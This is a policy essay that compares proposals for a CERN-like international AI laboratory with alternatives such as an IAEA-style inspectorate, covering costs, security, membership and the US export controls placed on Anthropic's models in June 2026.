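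The AI Safety Project would resemble CERN in its scale and in drawing researchers from many countries. Its results would mostly be worth sharing, because every country benefits if other countries' AI is safer. But unless it trained its own models, it would depend on companies for access to theirs, whereas CERN's physicists do not need a competitor's permission to use the accelerator. A company could set conditions on what the researchers publish, or refuse access to its newest model, which would leave the project knowing most about models that were already out of date.

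Chatham House has also considered whether CERN could be a model for governing AI, in what it calls an environment of "depoliticized cooperation". It is mainly interested in making AI safe, ethical and legal. A laboratory could help with this by producing knowledge, but CERN has no power to regulate anyone. A body that tested companies' models and could stop their release would be closer to an inspectorate, even if it employed excellent scientists. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for such a body instead, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

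### Building frontier AI together

Other proposals would have governments develop the most capable models themselves. Ho and colleagues' second relevant design, the Frontier AI Collaborative, is a partnership between governments and companies that would develop or obtain advanced AI and distribute it internationally. Its main purpose is to give access to countries that can't build such models, especially poorer ones. Private companies would continue their own work, and some would be partners.

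CERN's members founded it to do research themselves, not to supply a product to countries that couldn't make it, and poor countries outside Europe played little part. Like CERN, the Collaborative would pool money for something too expensive to build alone, but it would need contracts and rules about who may use the models and for what. In this respect it is closer to an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries.

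*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) focuses more on fairly rich countries that fear dependence on the United States and China. It proposes that these "bridge powers" build frontier AI jointly to keep their sovereignty and gain more say in global AI governance. It cites CERN and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus as precedents. Unlike CERN, Airbus competes with an American company for sales and makes military aircraft. Members of such a partnership would expect some return in jobs and orders, as members of the European Space Agency do.

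*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a different group, a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. This is one of four institutions in the proposal, which also include an inspection agency and a treaty modelled on the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. American leadership would bring in most of the leading companies, but it would give one country a position that no member has at CERN.

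Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*. He proposes that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project to develop AI securely, safely and in the interests of the whole world. He leaves several design choices open, including whether the project would have a single site, and he is not sure that the plan is the right one overall. He mainly wants the participants to stop racing one another, so most of the work that companies now do separately would have to move into the project.

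Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has used the CERN comparison in more than one way. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes his earlier remark that the world would need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke of an international equivalent of CERN when discussing the final steps towards AGI, which he wanted researchers to take in a rigorous scientific way. New Savanna (2026) reproduces his caveat that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international co-operation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

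His company is one of those that would have to give up their independence, so his support carries some weight. But he risks little by offering it while he believes the necessary agreement is out of reach.

### One laboratory and no competitors

The most radical designs would make the joint laboratory the only place where anyone may build frontier AI. The investor Ian Hogarth described one in the Financial Times in April 2023, shortly before he took charge of the British government's new AI taskforce. Experts would work on the most powerful systems at "the Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Building such systems anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only after the experts had shown them to be safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation.

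Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar idea the same year, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states would fund it jointly and share its benefits. They would also ban all other development of advanced AI, though companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and how they would enforce it.

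The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a design that does address enforcement. An inspection agency would check how countries used their computing power. Only countries that made a verifiable promise to follow safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips. One international facility would train all frontier models and share them with members under the agency's supervision. Enforcement depends on chips being hard to make, because a country that could produce its own would have less to lose by refusing inspection.

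None of these three designs has a precedent in CERN. CERN's members have always been free to build their own accelerators, and CERN competed with American and Soviet laboratories for decades. Hogarth and the others take the idea of joint ownership by states from CERN. They would add a global ban, which would do more than joint ownership to prevent a race.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* would support merging DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project if the merger came with a credible pause. But it says that the heads of the companies have too much ego to accept this, and that almost nobody explicitly argues for this version.

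### The main designs compared

| Design | Members | Money and role of companies | What it would share | Private frontier AI | What it keeps of CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE's laboratory | EU members and like-minded countries | Public money only; companies have no control | Knowledge, through visiting researchers | Continues | Treaty, single site, public funding |
| Institute designed by the Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as Britain and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years; companies contribute and buy licences | Open programmes; sensitive work stays inside | Continues | Pooled money, central site for researchers |
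| EU gigafactories | The EU, member countries and private partners | €20 billion of EU money planned in 2025; companies invest | Computing time | Continues | Expensive shared equipment |
| EFAI | Seven EU countries and the Commission | More than €1 billion at first; €800 million of private commitments | Open research, by early reports | Continues | A laboratory founded by several governments |
| AI Safety Project | International | Companies would need to provide access to models | Safety research | Continues | Researchers from many countries on one large project |
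| Frontier AI Collaborative | International, including poorer countries | Partnership of governments and companies | Access to advanced models | Continues | Pooled resources |
| Brundage's civilian project | Many countries | Countries and companies combine resources | Left open | Largely moves into the project | Joint civilian work |
| Future of Life Institute's facility | Countries that accept inspection | Companies no longer train frontier models separately | Finished models, under supervision | Ends | One central facility |
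| MAGIC | Countries that sign the ban | Member states pay; companies keep to narrow AI | Benefits, divided among members | Illegal | Joint ownership by states |

The designs that aim at the most powerful AI would publish the least. Researchers who want a public supercomputer can promise to release their models, much as CERN's collaborations publish their papers. The Centre for Future Generations would protect the weights of its most sensitive models, and Hogarth would keep whole systems on the Island until experts had judged them safe. A government that joined one of these secret laboratories would need the right to inspect it, because it could not read the results in a journal.

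## Whether the comparison survives commercial value and military use

Isidor Rabi kept a reactor out of CERN because he expected a reactor to attract commercial and military rivalry. Frontier AI already attracts both, so the record of the European space organisations is a better guide to AI than CERN's. The European launcher project of the 1960s failed partly because its members guarded their knowledge from one another. The European Space Agency (ESA) survived similar pressures by letting countries choose which programmes to join and promising them contracts.

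### Companies that are already ahead

CERN never had a commercial rival. A physicist who wanted higher energies than were available at home had to use another public laboratory. In AI, private companies own the leading models and employ many of the people who know how to build them. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put the value of one of these companies, the American firm Anthropic, at more than $900 billion in June 2026.

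Chatham House expects this to put a public laboratory at a disadvantage even if it works only on safety, because it would depend on companies for information they would rather keep secret. Companies that publish their findings do so after a delay. Researchers who want to work on the newest systems might therefore prefer a company, and safety researchers who moved to the laboratory would be further from the systems they worry about. Pay is another obstacle to recruitment. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which an intergovernmental organisation does not have.

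Supporters reply that money is not the only thing that matters. Holger Hoos of CAIRNE thinks a public laboratory would be a "beacon" for researchers worldwide, and some would surely accept lower pay to work there. Petropoulos and colleagues, who designed the €30–35 billion European institute, cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer will not necessarily win. But DeepSeek is a company too, and private developers can also use any cheaper ways to build good models.

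The supporters' argument is stronger for work that companies neglect. Chatham House mentions tests of a model's reliability, tools for auditing it and datasets for finding harmful biases. A company that pays for this work shares the benefit with its competitors, so it has reason to spend too little on it. A public laboratory could do the work well without building the best model.

Commercial value also affects what governments want in return for their money. CERN's members can publish a measurement of the Higgs boson because nobody can sell it. If a shared laboratory released a powerful AI model, firms in countries that had paid nothing could use it too. If the laboratory restricted the model, its members would have to agree whose firms could have it and at what price. ESA's members have settled such questions, but they needed much more complicated rules than CERN's.

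### What €35 billion would cost each country

Supporters of a joint European laboratory argue that frontier AI is becoming too expensive for most countries to develop alone. This was also the original case for CERN. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the computing cluster for a GPT-6-generation model would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and that a cluster for the next generation would cost ten times as much. At those prices, the €30–35 billion institute could afford one GPT-6-generation cluster but could not afford one for the generation after that.

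The table divides the institute's cost for its first three years according to the percentages that CERN uses for 2026.

| Member State | Share | Pays CERN in 2026 | Would pay the AI institute each year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | 252 million francs | €2.0–2.4 billion | €6.1–7.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | 186 million francs | €1.5–1.8 billion | €4.5–5.3 billion |
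| France | 12.96% | 160 million francs | €1.3–1.5 billion | €3.9–4.5 billion |
| Italy | 9.64% | 119 million francs | €1.0–1.1 billion | €2.9–3.4 billion |
| Poland | 3.31% | 41 million francs | €330–390 million | €1.0–1.2 billion |
| Estonia | 0.17% | 2.1 million francs | €17–20 million | €50–59 million |
| All 25 members | 100% | 1,232 million francs | €10.0–11.7 billion | €30–35 billion |

A franc is worth slightly more than a euro, so the yearly total is roughly eight to nine times what CERN's members pay now. The real bills would differ, because the institute would have other members and some funding from companies and the EU. But the example illustrates the political difficulty. Germany has refused to pay more for CERN's next collider, although a 12 per cent rise would cost it only about 30 million francs a year. Its share of the AI institute would be more than sixty times that.

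Governments could find such sums if they treated AI as industrial or defence policy. The EU and its members have already offered up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). But industry and defence ministries would expect contracts, jobs or military advantage for their money, and they would be less willing than science ministries to let the laboratory publish everything.

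Even with €35 billion, the institute could not match the companies. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, about six times what the institute would spend in a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since Microsoft also rents computers to customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. But CERN's members could match the best American accelerators by pooling fairly modest contributions, whereas even a very large European contribution to AI would leave the institute behind several companies.

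### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest commercial AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users. Anthropic therefore had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans.

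The government did not publish its order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5, and that they feared people could use it to find flaws in software. Finding flaws helps people repair software, but it also helps them break into it. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the government could check its claim against the order.

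According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order most likely relied on a 2018 law on exports of dual-use goods. Under that law, the Commerce Department can write privately to a company to say it needs a licence. The department had often done this for chips going to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that using export law against people who merely use a model was new.

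After about two weeks, the Commerce Department gave access to Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it lifted the controls completely, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The government may have been singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had declared a supply-chain risk in February, but OpenAI faced pressure too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organisations the government had vetted. An executive order that month had stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says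 the government has nevertheless created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

The episode is good evidence of how the United States now treats frontier AI, whether or not these models were dangerous. During the Cold War, the United States used export controls to keep a laser and similar equipment from the accelerator at Serpukhov, but it did not try to keep foreigners out of particle physics. In June 2026 it restricted the AI models themselves, with no exception for allies.

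This would be a serious problem for an international laboratory, because many of its staff would be foreigners wherever it was based. If it relied on an American company's models, its researchers could lose access to them in an afternoon. If it trained its own, it would still need chips, many of which are designed in America. European governments might not behave any better. A host country that thought a model could help someone break into its power grid would be under great pressure to control who used it, so the founding treaty would have to specify what the host could do.

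### Security and openness

CERN can employ people from many countries and receive thousands of visitors because it has little to hide. A laboratory that trained frontier AI would have to protect its model weights, since a thief who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs. The top two levels are meant to stop hostile governments.

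Staff at the highest security levels might work in windowless rooms without their phones. They might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and officials might ask about their finances, sex lives and relatives. Some facilities would admit only citizens of the host country. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruiting harder. They would also make it almost impossible to run a laboratory as CERN does, with visitors who work for universities around the world.

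Petropoulos and colleagues reply that only some of the work needs protection. The European institute they propose would publish the weights of its less dangerous models so that anyone could build on them. It would license more dangerous models to approved firms and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them without seeing the weights.

With tiered access, a shared laboratory would not have to publish everything, but its members would face disputes that CERN avoids. CERN's members settled the question of publication once, in the Convention. Members of the AI institute would have to decide how dangerous each new model was, and they would often disagree, because a model that a security ministry wanted to keep secret could also be worth a great deal to firms. As models became more capable, more of them would presumably move into the closed tiers, leaving the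 institute most open about the models its members cared least about.

### Decades and months

CERN plans its machines over decades. It can work slowly because a good measurement of a particle is still useful if it arrives late. In AI, a leading model may be out of date within a year. The United States imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within eighteen days, and CERN's Council might not have met in that time.

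Public laboratories also tend to buy equipment slowly. By the time governments agreed on a joint project, companies would probably have ordered most of the latest chips. Belfield therefore suggests that the project promise in advance to buy the next generation. The project would then get its chips, but members would have to commit the money before they knew exactly what they were buying.

Chatham House replies that AI computers are much quicker to build than accelerators, because engineers can add chips and servers in modules. Petropoulos and colleagues would also let a programme start once its director had spent three months defending the idea to the institute's leaders and outside experts.

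The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the laboratory that seven EU countries launched in December 2026, suggests that governments can move fairly fast. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for a non-profit European laboratory that had no settled funding, location or leader. If this was the forerunner of EFAI, as seems likely, it will have taken about fifteen months to go from those plans to opening in the second quarter of 2027. CERN's founders took almost five years to get from a speech to a treaty in force. But EFAI is small and did not wait for parliaments to ratify a convention, so a treaty organisation with a budget of €10 billion a year would take longer.

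Rapid progress in AI is a greater problem for a laboratory that wants to build the best model than for one that studies models. Researchers who work out how to detect deception in one model may be able to use the method on its successor. A laboratory that tries to sell a better model than its competitors has only until their next release to do so.

### Buying computers in pieces

Countries could not replace the LHC with several smaller rings, but they can divide computing power quite easily. A university with a thousand chips can do useful AI research, and a government can buy a thousand more the next year. The EU's gigafactories take advantage of this by dividing the chips among several sites. They should also attract at least €20 billion of private money.

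The case for founding a central laboratory is weaker for AI because, as with biology, each government can pay for much of the research at home. Shared computers are also less useful for the next project than CERN's old accelerators are, because AI chips go out of date in a few years.

Supporters can fairly reply that the largest training runs are much harder to divide. For now, developers train such a model on chips that are close together. Belfield says a project spread over several countries would be less efficient, cost more and be harder to secure. The European Commission has accepted a version of this argument on a small scale. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge will fund one project to train a large model instead of dividing the money among many, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Frontier AI, unlike most other AI research, therefore resembles accelerator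 physics in needing one big machine at a time.

### Rival powers as partners

CERN's members quarrelled over money, but none of them were rival superpowers. A global AI laboratory would need to include both the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. Chatham House compares relations between the two countries to a new cold war, and thinks it may be harder to start an international body now than it was just after the Second World War.

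The United States and Russia, though rivals, have worked together on other scientific projects, including the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER. Belfield does not find these precedents reassuring, because neither project has much military use. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI project "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because each side could gain so much by spying on the other.

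He instead proposes a US-led partnership with allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway shared the cost. The allies were in three tiers, and those in higher tiers paid more and received more technology and earlier access. The AI partnership would keep its computers in the United States under American guard. It would begin with a pilot project, and companies' own frontier projects could join later if the pilot went well.

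Belfield considers several ways of voting, including one vote for each country and extra votes for those that pay more. He thinks all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and inform or consult everyone else. CERN's members would not have accepted this from Germany, which pays only a fifth of the budget. The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave. They would also have some influence at the start, because the United States depends on Dutch firms for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan for chips.

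Belfield compares the partnership with a purely American project and a purely private one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgments, made almost two years before the order of June 2026. The order probably makes the partnership less attractive to allies, because it showed them what it is like to depend on American decisions they cannot influence. But it also gave them a reason to want a formal agreement. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* observes that allies can no longer take access to the most capable AI for granted.

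European politicians mostly concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Those who said so ranged from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of President Macron's party, to the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A European Commission spokesman also called the order a further sign that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. But The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* found that European experts disagreed about what to do next.

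### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some people who fear dangerous AI think a shared laboratory would solve the wrong problem. They think AI is dangerous mainly because nobody can make developers follow rules, which more research would not change. They argued in 2026 that governments should first agree on red lines, things no developer may build or let an AI do. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would then check that countries and companies complied. They worry that a new laboratory would just add another competitor, probably a slow one.

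This order of events has precedents. Governments agreed in 1985 to protect the ozone layer and set limits on particular chemicals two years later. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relies on the IAEA's inspectors, and the ban on chemical weapons has its own inspectorate.

Belfield describes how a similar system might work for AI. Before a very large training run, a company would have to notify its government and assess the risks. Auditors would receive reports on how much the biggest data centres were computing, without learning what the computations were. They could also send coded messages to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Governments could refuse new chips to a country or company that would not co-operate.

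Such checks might be easier for AI than for nuclear material because AI chips have fewer suppliers. Belfield reports that each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. The system would be much weaker if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, or with chips spread across many places. Belfield accepts that his proposals depend on the largest models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

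An inspectorate would avoid the two hardest problems of a joint frontier laboratory, because countries would not have to own secrets jointly or replace their companies. Rivalry between powers would remain a problem, since China and the United States would both have to let foreigners inspect facilities they regard as strategic. Both have accepted inspections under treaties on other weapons, so an inspectorate is more plausible than a shared laboratory, though still difficult.

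Governments can have both inspectors and researchers. Inspectors need to know what a dangerous model looks like, and finding that out takes laboratory research. Chatham House thinks a CERN-like body could complement regulators, and suggests that the IAEA or the organisation that sets rules for civil aviation may be a better model for other parts of the task.

### Which proposals survive

Shared computers for researchers largely avoid these objections. Such a project does not need to outperform companies or keep many secrets, and governments can choose how much computing to buy. CERN's scale of contributions would be a sensible way to divide the cost. But governments can build the project in pieces, so they hardly need a treaty that makes leaving slow. The EU already has a supercomputing partnership, which its members could expand without founding a new organization.

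An international safety laboratory is the best match for CERN. It could do valuable work that companies neglect, and it would cost much less than an institute that built frontier models. Its main weakness is that it would need access to models it does not own. Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises by companies would achieve much without laws behind them, and points out that aerospace firms already have to share safety information. Companies would also worry that a laboratory able to copy their models might let them leak. The founders should therefore secure binding rights of access and agree on security before they spend much on buildings. Even with those rights, the laboratory could deal with only some of the risks, because many harms depend on how people use a model and may not appear in laboratory tests.

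A European frontier laboratory may be worth having, but CERN is a poor model for it. The best argument for building one is that Europe might lose access to foreign AI models, and the events of June 2026 made that argument much stronger. Such a laboratory would compete with companies, keep some of its models secret and have members who wanted business for their own firms, so its founders would learn more from ESA. They would also have to choose between seeking the best model and settling for a fallback, which would be much cheaper and could arrive a little late. EFAI is a reasonable size for testing new ideas, but it cannot match the leading American models unless one of those ideas turns out to be exceptionally good.

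The comparison fails for a world laboratory that would be the only place to develop frontier AI. CERN never had a monopoly or the power to stop anyone else's research. The AI laboratory would have to unite rival powers and absorb the leading companies. Belfield notes that buying them at market prices would cost trillions, and Anthropic's value alone is more than twenty times the budget of the proposed European institute.

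Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, makes the best case for moving most frontier work into one project. He would start with a small group of companies and countries, which would first learn to protect their chips and data centres, then solve the main safety problems, and only then build much more powerful AI. He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, and that everyone should share the benefits of a technology whose risks they all bear. But he admits that the idea lacks a detailed plan for reconciling it with the interests of companies and governments.

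If creating the single laboratory also meant banning rivals, governments would need inspectors before they could trust the ban, because a country that stopped its own companies would want proof that others had done the same. Inspectors who could enforce such a ban could also enforce safety rules on several competing developers, so governments might then decide that they did not need a single laboratory.
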